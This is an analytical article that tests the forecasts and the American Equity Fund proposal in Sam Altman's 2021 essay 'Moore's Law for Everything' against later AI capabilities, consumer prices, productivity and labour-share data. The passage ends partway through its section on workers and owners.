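# Sam Altman's "Moore's Law for Everything" (2021) checked against later events

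## What the 2021 essay argued and proposed

Sam Altman, the chief executive of the artificial intelligence company OpenAI, published the essay *Moore's Law for Everything* on his website on 16 March 2021. He forecast that software would do more and more of the work people do, and that as a result most goods would become much cheaper and power would shift from workers to the owners of companies and land. He proposed an American Equity Fund, which would tax large companies and private land every year and pay every adult citizen a share. The title refers to Moore's Law, the observation that computer chips became about twice as powerful for the same price every two years. Altman wanted people who "can't afford what they want" to demand that housing, education and food get cheaper at the same rate.

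Altman was 35 when the essay came out. He had been president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019 and had co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit research lab in 2015, according to the speaker biography in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026). He had been OpenAI's chief executive since 2019, according to Wikipedia's *Sam Altman*. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute later recalled that most people outside the field did not know who Altman was. ChatGPT, the chatbot that made OpenAI famous, came out twenty months after the essay, and in *Reflections* Altman (2025) described the OpenAI of 2022 as "a quiet research lab". Altman wrote in the essay that the AI systems of March 2021 could learn and do useful things but were "still primitive". A year later he still thought that Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, was very far from being able to write a full program.

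### The argument

The essay moves quickly between technology, tax and politics. Its argument comes down to four premises and a proposal:

1. Software that learns and reasons will take over a growing share of human work.
2. The price of many kinds of labour will fall toward zero. Labour is the main cost at many points in a supply chain, so goods and services will become cheap too.
3. Power will move further from labour to capital, that is, from people who live on wages to people who own assets.
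4. Income tax, the traditional tool against inequality, will work badly, because many of the jobs that remain will create little of what the economy now counts as value.
5. Governments should therefore tax companies and land, which will hold most of the wealth, and use the tax to make every citizen an owner.

Most people both buy things and sell their labour, so cheap labour helps them in one way and hurts them in another. Altman named two ways to afford a good life, getting more money or paying lower prices. He did not work out whether wages or prices would fall faster, which would determine whether a worker who owns no shares ends up better or worse off. He warned that without a change in policy, "most people will end up worse off than they are today".

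Altman's case for falling prices rests largely on a thought experiment in which robots use solar power to build a house from materials they mine and refine on site. The house costs little more than renting the robots, and the rent falls too if other robots made them. The thought experiment assumes "land you already own", and land is the one input Altman expected to become more expensive, because its supply is fixed. He also admitted that over the previous couple of decades in the United States, televisions, computers and entertainment had become cheaper, while housing, healthcare and higher education had become much more expensive. He wrote that redistribution alone would not work if those costs kept soaring.

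Altman wrote that income tax "hasn't worked very well" for "a variety of reasons", which he did not list. To replace it, he preferred taxing companies' market value (the share price times the number of shares) rather than their profits, because companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them offshore. He also liked that a tax paid in shares would give citizens the same incentive as other investors. A citizen who owns part of Amazon, for example, wants its share price to rise.

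For land, he borrowed an idea from Henry George, an American political economist of the late 1800s who proposed a land-value tax, which is a tax on what a plot is worth without the buildings on it. A plot gains value from the employers, public transport and restaurants around it. Since the landowner did not create all of that value, Altman thought it fair for the rest of society to share the gain.

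### How far the claims can be tested

Only two sentences in the essay give a deadline for what AI will be able to do. Altman predicted that "computer programs that can think" would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, by March 2026. He predicted that they would do assembly-line work and "maybe even become companions" within ten years, by March 2031.

These are dated forecasts, but they are easy to meet because Altman did not specify how well a program must read a contract, how good the medical advice must be or how many people would rely on either. Even a program that summarises a lease badly has, in some sense, read a legal document. A more demanding test would need a standard that the essay does not supply, such as a comparison with practising lawyers and doctors. Altman put "maybe" before the forecast about companions, so it could not be proved wrong.

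Nearly all the essay's other predictions about AI's abilities fall "in the decades after that", when machines would do almost everything, including making new scientific discoveries. The essay sets no deadline for these predictions, but it does give an order: legal and medical advice first, then factory work, then science. If a machine made scientific discoveries before 2031, Altman's forecast would have been too cautious. He soon had doubts about such sequences himself. In an April 2022 post about DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, he recalled that people had once expected AI to affect physical labour first, then cognitive labour, and creative work last, if ever, and wrote that it now seemed to be going in the opposite order. The essay already partly reflected that view, since it placed legal and medical advice before factory work.

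Some of the undated claims cannot be tested yet. For example, Altman expected people to make more technological progress in the next 100 years than they had made since first controlling fire.

The warning that most people will end up worse off applies only if AI takes over much of the work and governments do not adapt, which makes it harder to check. If people are better off in 2031 without any new policy, Altman could reply that AI had not yet taken over enough of the work. That reply would not hold indefinitely, but he set no date after which it would fail.

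The essay's most famous line, about everything becoming "half as expensive every two years" for decades, begins "Imagine a world where". Readers have often, and understandably, taken it for a prediction. In March 2021 the technology news site Slashdot published *OpenAI's Sam Altman*, a digest of a press report in which the sentence is followed directly by "In this future", as though Altman had just described what was coming. As a prediction it would be extremely strong. Prices would halve five times in ten years, falling to one thirty-second of their original level, so a house that cost $320,000 in 2021 would cost $10,000 in 2031.

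Still, Altman called the idea "something technology can deliver" and wrote near the end that everything necessary "will be cheap". The fairest reading is that he forecast falling prices and used the rate as an illustration. Prices that had failed to halve by 2023 would therefore not refute him, but housing and healthcare prices that rose for decades while capable AI was in wide use would.

### The American Equity Fund

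Altman offered the fund "in the spirit of a conversation starter", but he gave it quite specific rules. Companies above a size he did not specify would hand over 2.5% of their market value each year in shares. Owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value each year in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive a yearly payment, part dollars and part shares, and could spend it on anything. Nobody could borrow against future payments, sell them or pledge them. Altman (2021) suggested a constitutional amendment setting the allowable range of the tax, to stop voters from awarding themselves ever larger sums.

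A company could pay most easily by issuing new shares worth 2.5% of its value, which would take no cash out of the business. The existing shareholders would bear the cost, because each would own a slightly smaller part of the company. After ten years of such payments, an owner who began with all of it would hold about 78%. Altman therefore insisted that the rate stay well below the average growth rate of companies.

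To stop companies from avoiding the tax by moving abroad, Altman proposed a test based on how much of their revenue came from America. Private companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue could let the tax build up for a limited number of years until they went public, or settle it in cash if they stayed private for long. He thought it was a larger problem that the tax would give companies a reason to return money to shareholders instead of investing it in growth, and he offered no remedy for this.

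To value land for the tax, Altman suggested using either a corps of federal assessors or the local governments that already value property for their own taxes. If too many sales in a district were far above or below the official estimates, the other properties there would be reassessed. If separating the value of land from that of buildings proved too difficult, he was willing to tax the two together at a lower rate, though this would no longer be a pure land-value tax.

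The best-known number in the proposal is a payment of about $13,500 a year for each adult, ten years on. Altman started from $50 trillion of company value and $30 trillion of private land, and assumed that both would double in a decade and that the new tax would knock 15% off both. Worked through, the sum looks like this:

| Step | Companies | Land | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in 2021 | $50 trillion | $30 trillion | $80 trillion |
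| Doubled after ten years | $100 trillion | $60 trillion | $160 trillion |
| Less 15% | $85 trillion | $51 trillion | $136 trillion |
| Yearly tax at 2.5% | $2.125 trillion | $1.275 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| Per adult, among 250 million | $8,500 | $5,100 | $13,600 |

The exact result is $13,600, which Altman put at about $13,500. If the fund passed on the shares as it received them, well over half of the payment would be in stock and about $5,100 in cash. The payment would go only to adult citizens and would rise and fall with the markets. It therefore differs from a universal basic income, which is a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions, though Slashdot's headline called it a basic income. The calculation is also slightly rough, because it divides the money among all adults although only citizens would qualify, and it counts all company value although smaller companies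 would pay nothing.

AI plays a small part in the $13,500 figure, although the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog reported that AI would create enough wealth within ten years to pay every American adult that amount. Altman assumed that company values would double by growing about 7% a year, which he took to be the average of the past century. He assumed faster growth than the historical rate only for land, because he thought investors would come to see how scarce it is. Any faster growth from AI would add to the payment, and cheaper goods would increase what it could buy. Without the doubling, the payment would be $6,800.

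The timetable fits the $13,500 payment less well. To soften the transition, Altman wanted the full 2.5% rate to apply only once gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of the economy, had grown by 50% from the day the law passed. He wrote that the previous 50% had taken 13 years, up to 2019. At that pace, even if Congress had passed the law on the day the essay came out, the full rate would not have applied until 2034, three years too late for the $13,500. So the payment does depend on AI speeding up the economy, which Altman was confident it would do. Once AI starts to arrive, he wrote, "growth will be extremely rapid". He did not say whether he meant nominal growth, which includes inflation, or real growth, which excludes it. Inflation alone could raise nominal GDP by 50%.

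Altman was just as confident that the fund could win political support. He believed that the United States was at a moment similar to the Great Depression, when Franklin Roosevelt built a safety net that nobody would have thought possible five years earlier. He predicted that politicians who took up the fund early would become "enormously popular".

### Later essays and statements

Altman has returned to these themes many times since, alone and with OpenAI colleagues:

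- 23 September 2024: in *The Intelligence Age*, Altman (2024) wrote that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, was possibly a few thousand days away.
- 5 January 2025: in *Reflections*, Altman thought that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year.
- 9 February 2025: in *Three Observations*, Altman warned that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up".
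- 10 June 2025: in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman declared that "the takeoff has started" and expected whole classes of jobs to go away.
- 23 September 2025: in *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman set the goal of a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week.
- 6 April 2026: OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper whose subjects, as Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reported, run from the tax system to the length of the workday.
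- 26 April 2026: Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, wrote that governments "may need to consider new economic models".
- 8 June 2026: Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want".
- 1 July 2026: Altman called in the *Financial Times* for a US-led forum on AI standards, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).
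- 23 September 2026: Altman told the United Nations that AI could resemble a new Renaissance or a new Industrial Revolution "of upheaval and disarray", a contrast that Koopman (2026), in *Sam Altman says we need another Renaissance*, attacked as bad history.

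## What AI systems can now do

Altman set no standard of performance for his two dated forecasts, so whether they came true depends on the test used. For law and medicine, possible tests are whether software can do the work, whether people use it for the work, and whether it may do the work without a professional taking responsibility. Altman wrote only that programs would "read legal documents and give medical advice", which requires ability and some use but not a licence.

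### Legal documents and medical advice, due March 2026

In February 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared legal AI products with practising lawyers on seven kinds of task, using material from law firms. The best products outscored the lawyers on four of them, including summarising documents and answering questions about them. The lawyers were better at redlining (marking proposed changes in a contract), scoring about 80% against 65% for the best product. The products tested are now nearly two years old. In the American Bar Association's technology survey for 2024, 30% of lawyers reported using AI, up from 11% a year earlier.

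AI software has given medical advice during real patient visits that was good enough to reduce clinicians' errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool built on an OpenAI model, which checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. There was no statistically significant difference in how many patients felt better afterwards, and OpenAI helped run the study.

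Giving patients useful advice is harder. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. Working alone, the chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used their usual methods. Participants left out important details or did not pick the right answer from the chatbot's suggestions. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may well ask better questions. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health.

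Permission to use AI for legal and medical work has expanded much more slowly than AI's abilities or its use. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit tailored legal or medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". There are small exceptions. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which software from the startup Doctronic renews some prescriptions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the software can renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. In 2025 the solicitors' regulator in England approved Garfield, a law firm that uses AI to recover small debts, but human solicitors remain accountable for its work.

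Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects predictions about AI it considers wrong, lists Altman's forecast as failed, mainly because no system does this work reliably "at professional standard without human oversight". Altman did not predict that. The entry also gives the predicted arrival as 2025, although the essay's five-year forecast runs to March 2026, and it counts the absence of assembly-line robots as a failure with more than four years left before the deadline for that prediction. As the essay worded them, the legal and medical forecasts both came true on time.

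### Assembly-line work, due March 2031

Robots have worked in car factories since 1961, so a robot on an assembly line does not by itself show that Altman was right. Most industrial robots repeat motions that an engineer has programmed, and they need each part to arrive in the same place. Altman was writing about "computer programs that can think", so a fair test is whether robots that learn their skills and can cope with some variation do paid production work over long periods.

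The robot maker Figure, which uses neural networks to control its humanoid robots, ran them for about eleven months on a working production line at a BMW plant in South Carolina. They did a narrow job, lifting sheet-metal parts from racks and placing them in a fixture for welding. In November 2025 Figure reported that the robots had loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours of running and had contributed to more than 30,000 cars. That is roughly 72 parts an hour. These numbers come from the company that sells the robots.

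Fitting components together is more demanding, because a robot has to sense whether a part is seated and adjust if it isn't. In January 2026 Hyundai, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, said it planned for its Atlas robots to put parts in order at a plant in Georgia from 2028 and to begin assembling components by 2030. If that schedule slips by much more than a year, Hyundai will miss Altman's deadline.

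OpenAI is building its own humanoid robot. Parvez (2026), in *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot*, reported that in October 2026 Altman called the robot's "brain" harder to make than its body. That fits the BMW case, where the body could already carry metal all day. It is fairer to leave the assembly-line forecast open, with a good chance of success, though someone who counts loading a welding fixture as assembly-line work could mark it as fulfilled already. For a clearer success, somebody would need to show by March 2031 that the same robot can learn many different stations on a line, keep pace with the line and rarely need human help.

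### Companions, due March 2031

A Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33% had used AI as a companion, 404 Media reported in November 2026. That easily fulfils Altman's forecast that AI would "maybe" become a companion, and does so more than four years early.

The forecast was also the easiest of the set. Replika, a chatbot that its makers sold as a friend, had been available since 2017, so a few people had AI companions before Altman wrote the essay. The number has grown since. The figure does not measure how much they valued the companionship, and it may cover anything from a single evening's use to a daily habit. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, though lonely people may be more likely to try it. About 93% of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship.

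### Scientific discovery, expected after March 2031

Altman predicted that AI would make new scientific discoveries in "the decades after" the first ten years, but it made some in mathematics almost five years before that period was due to begin.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The question, which dates from 1946, is how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than a square grid, and that the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*, as *n* to the power of 1 plus a term that shrinks to zero as *n* increases. The model showed that for infinitely many values of *n* there are arrangements with at least *n* to the power of 1 + δ pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Any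 fixed δ above zero, however small, is enough to refute the conjecture. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

The model was general-purpose and had not been built for this problem or trained specifically for mathematics. It used algebraic number theory, a field with no obvious connection to points on a plane. Several mathematicians qualified their praise, telling Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*) that proving Erdős right would have been mathematically richer than finding a counterexample. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". It applied existing tools where nobody had thought to use them.

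In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, and most results took about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

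On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Alpöge works for Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, and produced the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted it. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published on the Lean community blog.

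Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is the greater result, but the unit distance disproof fits Altman's forecast better. Altman expected machines to make discoveries themselves, whereas Alpöge guided Claude for months. According to a summary by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine contrasted that guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true, but they cannot yet explain why in a form that a person could follow, and they expect to spend years working out the proof's ideas.

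If mathematics counts as science, as it does for most people, Altman's forecast was too cautious by years. He may have meant only experimental science, however, because he wanted discoveries that would "expand our concept of 'everything'", which suggests new materials and medicines more than theorems. In laboratory science the forecast is still unresolved, and machines are a long way from doing "almost everything".

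### Why discovery came before factory work

In 2021, it was sensible for Altman to predict that AI would do assembly-line work before it made scientific discoveries. Proving theorems is among the hardest things people do, while most people can learn to put a metal part in a fixture. But different tasks are hard for computers. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in the 1980s that it was easier to give a computer an adult's skill at draughts than a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving.

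The difference now lies mainly in how much effort it takes to try something and check the result. A model can attempt thousands of mathematical problems at once using only computing power. OpenAI got one family of results for roughly every eleven problems it tried, which is an excellent rate for research because the failures can be discarded. A robot that placed one part in eleven correctly would be useless. Figure's target at BMW was to place more than 99% of parts correctly in every shift, and even at 99% a robot would drop or misplace hundreds of the 90,000 parts.

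Mathematical proofs are also easy to check. OpenAI described mathematics as a clear test of reasoning because "the problems are precise, potential proofs can be checked". A program such as Lean can check proofs without a human referee, which also makes mathematics a good subject for training. The model attempts a proof, the program accepts or rejects it, and the model learns from the result, a process that can run day and night. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American that AI systems "can play for longer and in more treacherous waters than mathematicians".

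Robots have to practise on physical hardware, which costs money, wears out and can't be sped up the way software can. Simulation saves some of that time, but friction, bent metal and loose cables are difficult to simulate well. Models learned mathematics from centuries of written work, but there is no comparable record of what workers feel when a part clicks into place.

The same obstacle could slow the other sciences. Altman expects large advances in biology and medicine in 2027, but he does not know how much slower research will become once it depends on data from physical experiments, and he said experts in those fields disagree widely about this. He was speaking on The a16z Show, the podcast of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in an episode released on 6 December 2026. 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026) is an abridged Chinese translation of the episode.

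### Machines that improve machines

The essay also predicted, again without a date, "a recursive loop of innovation", in which smart machines help people build smarter ones and progress speeds up. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman described the use of AI in AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He distinguished this from a system that rewrites its own code without human involvement.

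The most useful public measurements are in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, published in November 2026. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. Perplexity is another way to express the loss. A perplexity of four means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

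The evaluation organisation METR calculated from these data, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This is surprising because the usual scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and computing power, imply a slowdown, with each further improvement requiring more resources than the last.

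Altman's loop would produce an acceleration, but so would a few very good human ideas or a sudden increase in spending on computers, and these causes cannot be told apart from a loss curve. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which places the largest effect in the future. The loop has probably started, since AI now does a growing share of the work at the leading laboratories, but nobody outside them can say how much of the recent speed of progress comes from it.

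Altman's attitude to the loop in which AI helps build better AI has changed more than his forecast. In the essay, he called the revolution "unstoppable" and treated the loop as part of it. On The a16z Show, he described himself as a natural accelerationist who had regretfully concluded that "we are going to need common limits about how fast and how far" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reported that his confidence that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people was "not super-high".

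### Altman's later dates

Altman has made further forecasts since 2021, and some have shorter deadlines.

| Forecast | Written | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that do "real cognitive work" | June 2025 | 2025 | Already in use when he wrote |
| Systems that find novel insights | June 2025 | 2026 | Came true by May 2026 |
| Robots that do tasks in the real world | June 2025 | 2027, with a "may" | Narrow factory jobs only |
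| Superintelligence | September 2024 | "a few thousand days" | Open |

Altman's forecasts from June 2025 have done well. The best is the one about novel insights, because he named a single year and did so eleven months before the unit distance result. He also correctly predicted that insights would come before robots, reversing the order in his 2021 essay. He has since become less optimistic about robots. In *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn on a later podcast interview, 龙 writes that Altman expects robots to have their "ChatGPT moment", when the public adopts them, in two to three years.

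Altman's estimate of "a few thousand days" to superintelligence is much looser. Counted from 23 September 2024, 2,000 days end in March 2030 and 3,000 in December 2032. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, extended the range to 5,000 days, or mid-2038. Altman also wrote that it might take longer. Only about 800 days had passed by early December 2026, so it is too early to judge the estimate, although the results in mathematics make the earlier dates more plausible than they were in 2024.

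The claims in "Moore's Law for Everything" were harder to believe in October 2025. That month, the computer scientist Cal Newport quoted the essay's opening and compared it with OpenAI's business. Four years after the essay, he wrote, Altman was betting the company on selling advertisements against AI slop and computer-generated pornography. OpenAI had just released Sora, an app for sharing generated video, and Altman had announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. Newport made the fair point that a company about to automate most of the world's work should not need revenue from these products.

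Altman later conceded much of Newport's criticism. In the interview that 龙 reported, he explained that OpenAI had bought a huge amount of computing power in early 2025 and worried that revenue would not keep up. Consumer apps and media were a way to use the chips if sales were slow. He admitted that the company had tried to do too much, and it cut back to its main business of selling AI models. It did begin testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, so Newport was right about that. But his criticism turned out to be poor evidence that the technology was stalling, since OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture seven months later.

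Altman's statements about the singularity, the point at which AI changes the world faster than people can follow, are of little use as forecasts. In June 2025 he wrote that "we are past the event horizon". In July 2026 he said that "we are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). In December he told the a16z hosts that we are "on the eve" of it. He can hardly have meant all three literally. In July, Brian Jackson of the research firm Info-Tech proposed a stricter test, which includes AI setting its own goals and sustaining itself, and concluded that AI had not met it.

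According to 凤凰网's account of the December interview, Altman thought that people in 2000 could forecast 2020 fairly well and that people in 2020 could roughly forecast 2025, but that he could not confidently predict what would happen in 2029. He also thought that hardly any mathematicians or AI researchers had expected, at the start of 2026, what the models would prove by the end of that year. The essay's remaining deadline, for robots on the assembly line, is 2031.

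## Prices, growth and pay

Altman expected cheap machine labour to benefit most people through lower prices. The price of a loaf of bread covers the wages of the baker, the driver and the farmer, and a little of the wages of whoever built the oven, the lorry and the tractor. If machines did all that work for almost nothing, every firm in the supply chain would spend less on staff and supplies. Lower prices would also require competition, because a firm without rivals could keep the savings as profit.

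Altman's robot-built house takes this to the limit, because nobody along the way earns a wage.

### Prices since March 2021

Altman asked readers to imagine a world in which prices halved every two years. At that rate, goods that cost $100 in March 2021 would cost about $14 in December 2026. The table shows how American consumer prices actually changed. Most of the figures compare the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2021) index for March 2021 with the October 2026 figures in the Bureau's *Consumer Price Index* (2026). The tuition figures come from US Inflation Calculator (2026), a website that reproduces the official data.

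| What $100 bought in March 2021 | Cost in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| All items | $127 |
| Food | $130 |
| Housing (shelter) | $131 |
| Medical care services | $115 |
| College tuition and fees | $114 |
| Electricity | $142 |
| Computers and accessories | $102 (September) |

The computer row uses an index for wage-earning households, FRED's *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Wage Earners and Clerical Workers* (2026). FRED is the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

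Nothing in the table became cheaper in dollars. That alone is weak evidence against Altman, because the Federal Reserve aims for inflation of about 2% a year. If AI made everything easier to produce, the Fed could cut interest rates until prices rose anyway, and people would gain through higher pay instead. Comparing which prices rose faster than others is more useful.

Of the three costs Altman complained about most, housing has risen slightly more than prices in general, while medical care and college tuition have risen only about half as much. AI probably didn't cause the slowdown in tuition, because tuition rose by just 0.9% in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Tuition has risen faster lately, and in September 2026 it was 4% higher than a year earlier, its fastest rise since 2014 and slightly above inflation.

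An effect is more likely to appear in tax preparation, since AI can read the documents and fill in the forms. The price of tax preparation and accounting fell by almost 3% between July and October 2026. But the fall could easily be noise, because the sample is small and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 6. Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2026) gives a standard error of about two percentage points for a single month's change.

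Computers contain the chips that Moore's Law describes, so they should be the best case for Altman's argument. The price index for computers treats an improved machine sold at an unchanged price as a price cut. Even so, the index's fastest two-year fall since 2005 was 27%, from January 2005 to January 2007. The price of a computer also covers its screen, case, assembly, shipping and retailing, none of which follows Moore's Law.

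### What happens when labour becomes free

Suppose that labour accounts for $40 of a product that costs $100. If the cost of labour halves every two years and nothing else changes, the product will cost $80 after two years, $70 after four and $65 after six. The price will never fall below $60, because even free labour would reduce it by only 40% in total.

The other $60 also includes labour, in the wages that suppliers paid. Adding up the wages along every supply chain gives something close to the labour share, the part of income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. In American business it is a little over half. So if all labour became free and owners kept collecting the same income, the average price would fall by slightly more than half, about as much as Moore's Law would cut it in two years.

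For prices to keep halving, the cost of inputs other than labor must keep falling too. This is why Altman's argument relies on robots that build other robots. If robots also mine the ore, refine the metal and install the solar panels, then machines, materials and energy all get cheaper, and so does the next generation of robots. This is a good answer for anything robots can make more of, but not for land, because they can't increase its supply.

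A house that sold for $320,000 in 2021 might include a plot worth $100,000. If the cost of everything except the plot halved every two years, the house would cost about $107,000 after ten years. Another ten years of progress would save the buyer less than $7,000. A two-thirds price cut would still change most people's lives, but the house would cost far more than the $10,000 it would reach in ten years if the whole price halved every two years.

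Even this assumes that the price of the plot stays at $100,000. Buyers who save $200,000 on construction can offer more for a site near good jobs, and competing buyers will have saved just as much. Altman accepted the point in *Three Observations* (2025), where he expected many goods to become dramatically cheaper but wrote that the price of land "may rise even more dramatically".

The mix of household spending also limits how much cheaper goods can lower the cost of living. Shelter accounts for 35% of the consumer price index, while computers and their accessories account for 0.3%, so free computers would lower the index by only about 0.3%. As goods become cheaper, they take up less of a household's budget, and the cost of living depends more on whatever has not become cheaper.

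### The price that did collapse

The price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen much faster than Moore's Law. In *Three Observations*, Altman put the fall at about tenfold every 12 months. At that rate, the price falls 100-fold in two years, compared with twofold for chips under Moore's Law.

Independent measurements from 2025 support Altman. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a standard test of knowledge. Between November 2022 and October 2024, that price fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or roughly 19-fold a year. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task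 and the level of performance.

Altman's own example was careless, though. He wrote that the price per token fell by a factor of about 150 between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. OpenAI launched GPT-4 at $30 per million input tokens and GPT-4o at $5, a sixfold drop. Altman's figure is closer to the drop for GPT-4o mini, a smaller and weaker model that cost 15 cents.

List prices may also make AI look cheaper than it is. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*, OpenAI was looking to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026 with revenue of roughly $25 billion. Investors are therefore paying for much of the technology, but the gap does not prove that OpenAI sells below cost, because some of that computing trains future models rather than serving customers.

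Cheap AI has so far done little to lower other prices because most firms still pay for nearly everything they paid for before. A clinic that uses software to catch a doctor's mistakes still pays the doctor and the rent.

### Prices that AI has pushed up

AI has also made some things more expensive. The price index for computers fell slowly for years until December 2025, then rose 14% by September 2026, according to FRED. In October smartphones had their largest monthly price rise on record. Data centres compete with computer and phone makers for memory chips. In December 2025 Micron, one of the three big memory manufacturers, announced that it would close its consumer brand, Crucial, to supply AI customers instead. Tariffs could also explain part of the increase, and the price data alone don't show how much each factor contributed.

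Electricity is a less clear case. Its price has risen 42% since the essay, well above inflation, but a good part of the increase came in 2022, when natural gas was expensive and the AI boom had barely begun. Utilities have also been replacing old power lines. Since then, data centres have added to demand and raised bills in some regions.

Altman wrote in *Three Observations* that the cost of intelligence and the cost of energy "constrain a lot of things". The robot-built house in "Moore's Law for Everything" requires both to be cheap. Since 2021, intelligence has become far cheaper, but energy has become more expensive.

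### Growth and productivity

Inflation makes the price data harder to interpret, so output per hour of work is a better test of Altman's mechanism. For an hour's pay to buy twice as much every two years while workers' share of income stays the same, output per hour has to grow by about 41% a year.

US output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. At that rate, output per hour doubles in 28 years.

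CSIS doubts that technology explains even this. Output per hour can rise because firms bought more equipment or worked their existing staff and machines harder. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's measure of utilization-adjusted total factor productivity removes both effects, and it grew by 0.07% over the same four quarters. The measure is noisy over a single year, and a new technology can take years to raise productivity while firms learn to use it. Still, 0.07% is less than would be expected if AI had already sped up the economy.

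Total output shows no sign of the "extremely rapid" growth Altman forecast. Real GDP grew by about 6% in 2021, as the economy recovered from the pandemic. It then grew by between 2% and 3% in each of the next four years, which is ordinary for the United States.

AI has clearly increased spending. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that, without investment in data centres and information processing technology, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). Many readers took this to mean that the economy was growing almost entirely because of AI.

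The calculation overstates AI's importance because much of the equipment is imported. When a US company buys a $10 million server rack made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $10 million. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so US GDP does not change. Using the national accounts for the first three quarters of 2025, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found that the boom gave demand a very large boost and GDP a smaller one once they subtracted imports.

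The productivity figures CSIS cites show hardly any gain from technology, so AI seems so far to have affected the economy mostly through the construction of data centers. The essay's forecast depends on what those data centers will do once they are running.

### Workers and owners

Altman's forecast that power would shift from labour to capital seems, at first glance, to have held up better. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of output in American non-farm business at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947.

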